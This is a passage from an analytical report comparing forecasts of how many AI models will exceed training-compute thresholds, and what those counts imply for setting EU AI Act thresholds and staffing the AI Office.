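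The run with GATE's training share needs more caution because it has 46 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, twice as many as the main forecast and nearly twice the 24 that Epoch AI knew of. Kumar and Manning fixed the largest model of 2024 at the size of GPT-4o, so roughly doubling the training compute halves the largest model's share of it and doubles the number of models. The 23 extra models stay in the cumulative total and make up about two-fifths of the 2028 gap between this run's 221 models and the main forecast's 165. Starting from the main forecast's 23 models and adding this run's growth after 2024 would give 198.

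### More small models

The run with k between 0.5 and 0.7 gives by far the highest count at 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning included it to allow for the smaller models missing from their data. A lower k moves compute from the largest models to smaller ones, and because each small model needs little compute, a modest shift adds many models.

The formula for N can be extended to other values of k. A narrow range of sizes around m uses compute in proportion to k × m^(k−1). Dividing by the compute of one model, m × L × C, and adding up all sizes from the threshold to the largest model gives:

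N = (k ÷ (1 − k)) × ((L × C ÷ T)^(1−k) − 1) ÷ L

The table shows how many models this puts in each band when the largest-model share is 15%.

| k | Compute in the top band | Top band | Second band | Third band | Fourth band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 92% | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 16 | 20 | 25 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 16 | 25 | 39 | 62 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 15 | 38 | 95 | 240 |

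The number of models in the top band hardly changes with k, but the number in the fourth band rises from 15 to 240 when k falls from 1 to 0.6. A lower k therefore has little effect on the number of models above a threshold near the frontier, but greatly increases the number above a threshold several orders of magnitude lower.

In 2024, the largest model in the forecast used less than four times the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and a low k gives a slightly lower count than the main forecast, 19 models instead of 23. By 2028, the largest run is about three orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP, and the low-k count is more than twice the main forecast. At 10^26 FLOP, which is closer to the frontier, a low k raises the 2028 count only from 81 to 113. With k = 0.6 and a starting count of 19 models, the reconstruction gives 360 models above 10^25 FLOP and 112 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, almost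 exactly the published medians of 359 and 113.

Kumar and Manning didn't derive the range of 0.5 to 0.7 from data on the missing models, but the result is about the right size. In May 2025, notable models made up less than half of those that Epoch AI knew of above 10^23 FLOP, a level more than three orders of magnitude below the largest run. A count of notable models that far below the frontier would need to be at least doubled, and k = 0.6 roughly doubles the count for 10^25 FLOP in 2028. For a regulator who wants to know about all models above the EU threshold, 359 is therefore more useful than 165, though much less certain.

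### A duplicated table

Kumar and Manning also ran the forecast with k between 0.7 and 0.9, but the paper's results for that run are identical to those for GATE's training share, including the intervals. One of the two tables must be a copying error, almost certainly the one for k. Its count for the end of 2024 should lie between the 19 of the lower-k run and the 23 of the main forecast, but it is 46. The larger training share would produce a doubling in 2024.

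In January 2026, the preprint's public record still listed only the original version from April 2025. The results for this run would have to come from a later version with a corrected table. Until one is available, the reconstruction with k = 0.8 gives about 230 models above 10^25 FLOP and 93 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The 221 in the duplicated table happens to be close to the reconstruction's 230, but the table's values for earlier years are far too high to use.

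## Testing the projections against each other and against events

Epoch AI tested a simplified version of its projection method against past data, and Kumar and Manning tested their own method on years they had already used to fit it. Readers can now also compare the projections with each other and with some released models.

### The tests on past data

A backtest gives a projection method only the data up to a past date and compares its output with what followed. Epoch AI ran two backtests, one with data through 2022 and one with data through 2019, to predict the number of new models in 2024 at four thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models with the 2022 cutoff and 8.5 with the 2019 cutoff.

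About 20 models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so a prediction off by five models at that threshold would have an error of about 25%. The average error doesn't show which thresholds had the largest errors, or whether the predictions were too high or too low.

The backtest also covers only part of the method, because Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of deriving compute from hardware spending, chip prices and training time. The result is therefore not evidence for the projected $200 billion cluster in 2030. Both runs end in 2024, so one unusual year could distort both results. The database was still missing some 2024 models in spring 2025, so a prediction that looked accurate then may turn out to be too low.

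Kumar and Manning ran their method for 2020 to 2023, an exercise they call a retrodiction. The table gives the observed cumulative count for each year, then the method's median and 90% interval.

| End of year | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2; 1 (0–4) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) |
| 2021 | 9; 13 (8–27) | 3; 2 (0–3) | 0; 0 (0–0) |
| 2022 | 29; 29 (19–60) | 8; 8 (3–10) | 0; 0 (0–0) |
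| 2023 | 54; 54 (36–128) | 19; 22 (13–44) | 4; 4 (0–5) |

All 12 observed counts are inside the intervals. Four of them are zeros that were almost certain to be inside, because even the largest model of the year was below the threshold. If the other eight were independent, well-calibrated 90% intervals would contain all of them about 43% of the time. But they aren't independent, because each total includes the models from earlier years, so the result is weaker evidence for the method than 12 independent successes would be.

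The larger problem is that Kumar and Manning chose the method's settings from data for 2017 to 2023, so the retrodiction shows only that the method can reproduce the years it was fitted to, which a poor forecasting method could also do. The retrodiction also treats all largest-model shares as equally likely, which the main forecast does not. Making the same assumption in the main forecast would lower its median for 2028.

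The same data provide a better check of the method's core. If the largest model takes a share L of the year's training compute, about 2.30 ÷ L models should fall within one order of magnitude of it. GPT-3's share of 46% in 2020 implies 5 models, and Kumar and Manning observed 7. For 2022, a share of 15% implies 15, and they observed 16. For 2023, Gemini Ultra's share of 37% implies 6, and they observed 11. The formula's results rise and fall with the observed counts but are too low in all three years.

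### Comparing the projections on the same dates

Epoch AI gives its counts for the start of each year and Kumar and Manning give theirs for the end, so Epoch's figure for 2027 corresponds to Kumar and Manning's for 2026. The table compares the median counts above 10^26 FLOP.

| End of year | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | about 30 | 24 (12–38) |
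| 2027 | about 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | about 137 (interpolated) | 81 (45–148) |

The projections are close through 2026, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is 1.7 times Kumar and Manning's and almost at the top of their interval. The projections are closer on when much larger models will arrive. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2028 in Epoch AI's median scenario, and Kumar and Manning's median count for that threshold rises from zero to three that year.

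Most of the 33-model gap at the end of 2027 comes from that year's releases. Epoch's totals imply about 50 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027, while Kumar and Manning's imply 23. The next table replaces Kumar and Manning's assumptions with Epoch's, one at a time, using the simple reconstructions from the previous two sections.

| Change | New models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning's median | 23 |
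| Keep the training share at 40% instead of cutting it to 30% | 25 |
| Raise the largest run to Epoch's level, about 8 × 10^27 FLOP | 29 |
| Spread the models over sizes as Epoch does | 36 |
| Let the yearly number of notable models grow from 61 to 85 | 50 |

The growing number of models explains about half of the gap for that year. Epoch AI takes this growth as an input, whereas Kumar and Manning's yearly count rises only because the largest run moves further above the threshold.

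The two projections also differ in how concentrated models are near the largest training run. For 2027, Epoch's inputs imply about nine models within a factor of ten of the largest run, compared with about 15 for Kumar and Manning's. But Epoch's totals imply about 41 more models between 10^26 FLOP and a tenth of the largest run, compared with about eight for Kumar and Manning's. The two methods therefore diverge most at thresholds one or two orders of magnitude below the largest run. The training share, on which published estimates differ widely, has only a small effect here.

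These steps rely on rounded totals, and a different order would divide the gap somewhat differently.

### Why their agreement is weak confirmation

The similar results for 2025 and 2026 add little confidence, because both projections use Epoch's database of notable models. A missing model or an error in a compute estimate therefore affects both. Kumar and Manning also took the size of the largest 2024 model from Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o.

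The people involved also overlap. Kumar and Manning thank Epoch's Josh You for feedback. Epoch AI thanks Romeo Dean, whose compute forecast gets three-quarters of the weight in Kumar and Manning's growth rate. This is normal in a small field, but it makes shared assumptions more likely. An independent check would need different data, such as the notifications providers send to the AI Office.

### The count above 10^25 FLOP since 2025

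Kumar and Manning's median projection is 45 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 (90% interval 32 to 64) and 77 at the end of 2026 (51 to 119). Epoch AI's public list had 33 in late November 2026, which looks like a large shortfall.

Developers may have trained fewer such models, they may have trained them without disclosing the compute, or Epoch may have stopped updating the list. The list is at least out of date, since it doesn't include Grok 4. Epoch AI elsewhere describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so neither size nor missing data can explain its absence.

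A fair comparison must therefore stop at mid-2025. Epoch AI's list has 11 models released in the first half of that year, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the full year is 22 new models. Releases were on pace to match the forecast, although the evidence for seven of the 11 is only speculative. The list's total of 33 had already passed the lower end of the forecast interval for the end of the year.

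At the 2024 pace of about two models a month, the total would reach 45 by the end of 2025 and 69 by the end of 2026. Both totals are within the forecast's intervals, but they are extrapolations, so they can't confirm the forecast.

Releases since then make a stall unlikely. Six models released between November 2025 and June 2026 set new records on Epoch AI's capability index: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. All came from companies with ample hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run, and none is on the list of 33. But if OpenAI built its four models on one pre-training run, they would count as one model under Epoch's rule, and the six releases would add only three to the total.

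The number of releases is also compatible with the forecast. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses Epoch's data and lists 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, 12 from Google, seven from Anthropic and five from xAI. Many of these 43 are probably small versions or variants of other models, but only about half would need to qualify to reach the 22 new models that Kumar and Manning forecast, even without any from other companies.

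### The count above 10^26 FLOP

A shortfall at 10^26 FLOP is more likely to be real. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median projection is 10 models and Kumar and Manning's is 7. Epoch's list has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and adding Grok 4 brings the count to three. Only the two xAI models have estimates far above the threshold. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 extends below it, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3's pre-training run, Epoch's rule would count those two as one model.

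GPT-4.5 may also be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts its pre-training cost at around $200 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, that buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the listed figure. The number of known models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 is therefore between one and four, depending on GPT-4.5 and the other two uncertain cases.

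A count of four would be within Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11. To reach Epoch's 10, at least six more models with undisclosed compute would have to be above the threshold, nearly all of them released in the second half of 2025. That is possible, but OpenAI's main release of that period was probably below the threshold.

### Why leading models stopped growing for a time

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. After that, by Epoch's rough estimate, post-training with new reinforcement learning methods could give a developer the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

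In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training spending. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

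Other developers also held back. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so most leading models of that period were below 10^26. The models trained with the most compute weren't always the best, so companies competing on quality had less reason to cross 10^26 than the projections assumed. This is the best evidence that part of the shortfall at 10^26 is real. Holding back has little effect on the count at 10^25, because such models can still exceed that threshold comfortably.

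The effect may not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further growth would then need much more total compute. Epoch expected developers to return to the earlier trend and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capability index in September 2026, according to its *Data Insights*, but no public compute estimate shows whether the prediction was right.

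The growth of reinforcement learning also makes the projected count harder to check. An outsider who can estimate only the pre-training compute may put a model below 10^26 FLOP when its total is above, and wrongly conclude that fewer models passed the threshold than projected.

### Hardware grew faster than the known runs

A shortage of chips could explain a lack of very large runs in 2025. Josh You estimated that a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, according to Transformer. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and by one estimate 44% of its compute went to serving users. Josh You called tying up half of the company's chips for three months "pretty irresponsible", and expected no new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

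By August 2026, hardware was a much weaker explanation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis data centre had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. At about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the whole site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days and 10^27 in three weeks. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI) shared the site, so it wasn't all available for one run. But other companies also had large sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed three sites above 800 MW, including one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI.

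According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch's investment projection also looks low so far. Its median path reaches about $12 billion for the largest run's hardware by August 2026, but Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion. That cost may include buildings and power, but even half of it would exceed $12 billion.

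Epoch's median scenario projects that the largest training run will reach about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, nearly five times the compute used to train Grok 4. No developer has confirmed a run of that size. Much of the extra capacity probably went to other work or to undisclosed runs.

The important figure for Kumar and Manning is total compute, which they expect to grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Stanford HAI reports that total capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Both rates are lower than 4.1, but they cover the whole world. If leading developers' share of that compute also grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, as Dean forecast, their compute would grow by a factor of 3.8 to 5 a year.

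Even a growth rate of 2.5 would change the forecast only moderately. In the reconstruction, it lowers the number of models projected by the end of 2028 from 163 to about 143 above 10^25 FLOP, and from 78 to about 58 above 10^26 FLOP. The count depends on the logarithm of compute, so this error affects it less than it would affect a forecast of the largest training run's compute.

### Fewer notable models than the trend

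Epoch's other main assumption is that developers release more notable models each year. The database currently shows a decline. Stanford HAI counted 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025 in a copy from 12 February 2026. These totals are not comparable with Epoch's starting value of 61 for 2025, which covers only models with their own training run and a compute estimate, but the direction of the trend is still informative.

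Reporting lag probably explains part of the drop, especially for 2025, since the copy dates from six weeks after the year ended. But the 2024 figure was still 18% below 2023's after more than a year for late additions. If the number stayed at 61 a year and the proportion above each threshold followed Epoch's median, the count above 10^26 FLOP would be about 63 at the end of 2027 instead of 80, and about 150 by the start of 2030 instead of 235. That would roughly halve the 2027 gap with Kumar and Manning.

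### What open-weight models can add

Many developers of models with downloadable weights publish enough to calculate the training compute, which allows a partial count that doesn't depend on closed companies. No one appears to have published such a count for the 10^25 FLOP threshold since mid-2025.

Fewer new models probably exceed 10^25 FLOP than their performance suggests. A dense model with 405 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4 trillion tokens, whereas a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 42 trillion. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A model can therefore perform close to the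 frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which is a reason not to add new models to the count based on performance alone.

### Which forecasts can be scored

The table covers the forecasts for dates up to the end of 2026. "Known" means a public estimate or reasonable inference puts a model above the threshold.

| Threshold and date | Median (90% interval) | Evidence by late November 2026 | Result |
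|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2024 | Kumar and Manning: 23 (18–27) | 24 known | Accurate, but partly built in |
| 10^25, end of 2025 | Kumar and Manning: 45 (32–64) | 33 known by mid-2025 | Lower end passed, median unconfirmed |
| 10^26, end of 2025 | Kumar and Manning: 7 (3–11) | 1 to 4 known | Open |
| 10^26, end of 2025 | Epoch AI: 10 | 1 to 4 known | Open, probably too high |
| 10^25, end of 2026 | Kumar and Manning: 77 (51–119) | No current public total | Too early |
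| 10^26, end of 2026 | Kumar and Manning: 24 (12–38); Epoch AI: about 30 | No current public total | Too early |
| 10^27, end of 2026 | Kumar and Manning: 2 (0–5) | None confirmed | Too early, zero would fit |

Kumar and Manning used the already known size of 2024's largest model as an input, which partly determined the result for that year.

Someone with the current database file could now check the forecast for the end of 2025. They would count models released by 31 December 2025, treating variants of the same training run as one model. They would report one total for models with a numerical compute estimate above the threshold and another that adds models that may exceed it but lack an estimate. If the larger total matches the forecast and the smaller one falls far short, undisclosed compute is more likely to explain the gap than a real shortage of models.

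Late 2027 is a better time than January 2027 to score both projections for 2026. Because of reporting lag, a January count would miss some models and make both projections look too high.

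## Using counts to set thresholds and plan oversight

A count shows how many models a threshold covers and how that number changes if the threshold moves, but not how many of those models are dangerous. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute works better as an initial filter than other proposed metrics, but is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine safety measures on its own. They think crossing a threshold should trigger a notification and closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations and risk assessments, whose results can inform which measures a developer has to take. A count of models above the threshold therefore mainly measures the regulator's workload.

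### Three designs compared

Legislators can leave a threshold fixed, raise it in steps, or tie it to the compute used in the largest training run. With Kumar and Manning's forecasts, they can compare the three designs by the number of new models each would cover per year.

| Design | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Stepped: 10^25 in 2025, 10^26 in 2026 and 2027, 10^27 in 2028 | 22 | 17 | 23 | 17 |
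| Relative: at least a tenth of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The first two rows are approximate because they are differences between the median totals for successive years. The dates of the steps are an example and don't come from any proposal.

### Leaving the threshold fixed

A fixed threshold is easy to plan for, because a developer knows years ahead whether a model of a given size will be in scope. It also suits risks that depend on what a model can do, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon keeps that ability when another company trains a larger one.

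As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI cites (1.8 to 5.3 times a year), the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 to 150 over three years. A developer in 2026 could therefore match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A fixed threshold covers more models each year, but it also misses a growing number that are as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

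Regulators would have to lower the threshold every year to keep it at the same level of capability. Erben and colleagues consider this a last resort because a lower threshold could cover many older models. They would rather use other regulatory tools for capabilities that now take little compute to reach.

A regulator that keeps a fixed threshold has to oversee a growing number of models. Kumar and Manning suggest making the duties lighter for less risky models while hiring more staff, or excluding some models from the rules. The think tank ICFG proposes a third tier for the EU, for models presumed to pose "severe systemic risk" because their training compute exceeds a higher threshold, but doesn't specify that threshold. If it were 10^27 FLOP, the top tier would include 27 of the 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's median projections.

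### Raising it in steps

In an October 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advise raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and argue that the current 10^25 FLOP threshold also covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. Heim is a co-author, so the study is not independent of his earlier paper.

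The proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP did not fit that aim at the time. Of the 25 models with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only two are above it. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered 12 of the 25, or at most 20 models if the eight without an estimate also exceeded it. Erben and colleagues expected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to grow quickly, and their projections for three dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. The case for 10^26 is stronger now because Kumar and Manning's median projection is 24 models above that level by the end of 2026, though few of those are publicly known.

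One increase in the threshold would not be enough. If the largest run grows 4.1 times a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so tenfold steps would be needed roughly that often. The timing of each step matters a lot, because in 2027 a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover about 23 new models and one of 10^27 about eight. Smaller, more frequent steps avoid such large changes in coverage. Erben and colleagues calculate that, with reviews every six months, each review should allow for training compute to double before the next.

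Frequent threshold changes can affect developers mid-run, because training typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds. Fixed review dates also allow developers to time their projects around them. In their detailed chapter, Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster but would need more staff and leave developers less certain.

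### Tying it to the largest run

Kumar and Manning describe how a relative threshold could work. At the start of a three-month period, the regulator notes the largest training run to date. Any model trained during the next three months is in scope if it comes within one order of magnitude of that run or exceeds it. They forecast the number of new models a year for this distance and two others, with 90% intervals in brackets:

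| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude (at least 32% of its compute) | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| 1 order of magnitude (at least 10%) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude (at least 3%) | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

The medians barely change, which is this design's main attraction for a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But they are stable largely because Kumar and Manning draw the largest-model share from the same range every year. Actual numbers have varied more. From 2020 to 2023, developers released 7, 19, 16 and 11 notable models within one order of magnitude of the largest. A regulator that chose this design should be able to handle about 30 models in a year, even though the median is 15.

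Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is lower, at 11 such models, but its scenarios range from 3 to 56. The oversight workload under a relative threshold is therefore stable only if compute stays about as concentrated as it is now.

The main objection to a relative threshold is that it stops covering models that may still be dangerous. In the reconstruction of Kumar and Manning's forecast, the largest run of 2028 takes about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as Grok-3 would be well below that. But even at the slow end of the estimates, three years of algorithmic progress would make it as capable as a model trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP using 2025 methods.

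How much this matters depends on the risk. If a model can help an attacker break into computer systems, defenders with access to better models may be able to offset some of the danger. If it can help with biological weapons, it is much less clear that a better model elsewhere protects anyone. Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold is meant to detect new capabilities early or to cover every model that has reached a given level. A relative threshold serves only the first purpose.

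A threshold set relative to the largest training run also requires someone to know how large that run is. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest known estimate was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a threshold one order of magnitude lower would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A developer that started a 2 × 10^25 run in January would have been in scope at first, while one that started an identical run in April would not. This uncertainty is limited because the threshold only rises (unless someone revises an estimate downwards), so waiting can free a developer from duties but cannot add any.

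False claims are a more serious problem. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. One rumour was that xAI had completed a 10^27 FLOP run by late 2025. A regulator that believed it would have raised the threshold from 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's compute, to 10^26 FLOP, cutting the number of models on Epoch's list at or above the threshold from six to two. A secret run has the opposite effect, leaving the threshold too low, so that it covers more models than intended. Regulators could therefore reasonably ignore any run that its developer has not documented to them.

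### From models to workload

The number of models above a threshold needs several adjustments before it can help with staffing. One example is Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

Some of these models will never be available in the EU. On Epoch's mid-2025 list, five of the 33 models came from developers in China or Saudi Arabia. If developers in those countries accounted for the same share in 2026 and none of their models were available in the EU, 27 would remain. The true number is probably higher, because some of these developers publish their weights.

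Providers can also contest the classification. A successful rebuttal shortens the list of regulated models, but the AI Office still has to assess the argument. Early rebuttals are especially hard to judge, because providers may have to notify before training starts, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could then compare their planned models with existing ones.

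Designations of models below the threshold add to the total. As a hypothetical example, three such designations would bring it to 30. They could become more common if the Commission gave more weight to how widely people use a model. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, another Joint Research Centre study found that this could increase the number of regulated providers. The size of that increase can't be predicted from compute counts.

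Companies that modify existing models probably add nothing to the total for now. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed that no modification in use was large enough to count.

The result is about 30 models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, and at that ratio 30 models would come from about 11 providers. The work of reviewing companies' safety procedures grows with the number of providers, while the work of evaluating models grows with the number of models.

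Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the AI Office worked on AI safety shortly before the office's enforcement powers took effect. That is 1.3 people for each of the 30 new models, and they must also handle older models and incident reports. If the number of new models rises from 32 to 48 by 2028, keeping the same ratio would take about 60 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030, but those staff would supervise all general-purpose models, including the much larger group below 10^25 FLOP.

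Planning only for the median would be risky because the upper end of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2028 is almost twice the median.

### The first information requests

The AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, give some idea of how many companies it deals with. More than 30 companies received requests about training-data summaries and copyright. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not say how many companies received separate requests about safety and security, which covered independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release.

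Some press reports conflate the two. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, links recent hacking incidents involving AI models to the requests sent to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) does much the same. If Mondaq is right, the figure of more than 30 applies only to the training-data requests.

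The threshold for training-data summaries is 10^23 FLOP, so the figure is little help in estimating the number of systemic-risk models, and its closeness to the 33 on Epoch's list is a coincidence. The figure suggests that the AI Office knew of more than 30 providers of models above that threshold that had not complied, so the total number of providers, including those that had complied, must be higher.

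In October 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen named two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The report does not specify which set of requests the Chinese companies received. Borak's article appeared on 26 August, so the date of 29 August given by Mondaq and Help Net Security is too late, and Mätzler's date of 24 August is more likely.

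These powers could eventually produce a much better count, because a provider that refuses a request to state its training compute, or gives a misleading answer, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters.

### Powers and proposals to change the EU threshold

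The Commission has both the power and the duty to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act. Article 51(3), as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, says that the Commission "shall adopt" such acts as technology evolves. Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary, though the Commission decides when that is the case.

Several parties have called for the power to be used. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. The advice from Erben and colleagues followed in October, but it is an external study and does not represent the Commission's position.

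In the internal note that made a threshold review a priority for 2026, summarised by LexisNexis, the Commission also "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. This weakens the case for raising the threshold soon. Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate dangerous models below it one by one. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP before the Commission had refined its criteria, it would have to use unfinished criteria to designate dangerous models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

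The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act so far.

### The official list of systemic-risk models

Article 52 requires a list of systemic-risk models, which would be the first official count. No list appears to be public as of late November 2026, more than a year after providers' duties began. The Commission may be working from notifications it has not disclosed, or few providers may have notified it. The first explanation is plausible because the Commission has generally been reluctant to name the companies it contacted in August, but there is no direct evidence for either.

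When the Commission publishes its list, the most useful comparison with public counts will be name by name. A model that is on Epoch's list but not the Commission's may have been below the threshold, or its provider may have won a rebuttal, kept it out of the EU or failed to notify. A model that is only on the Commission's list may have used more compute than outsiders thought, or the Commission may have designated it on other grounds. If the list identifies those models, it could settle many of the cases that Epoch could not rule out, even if it gives no compute figures.
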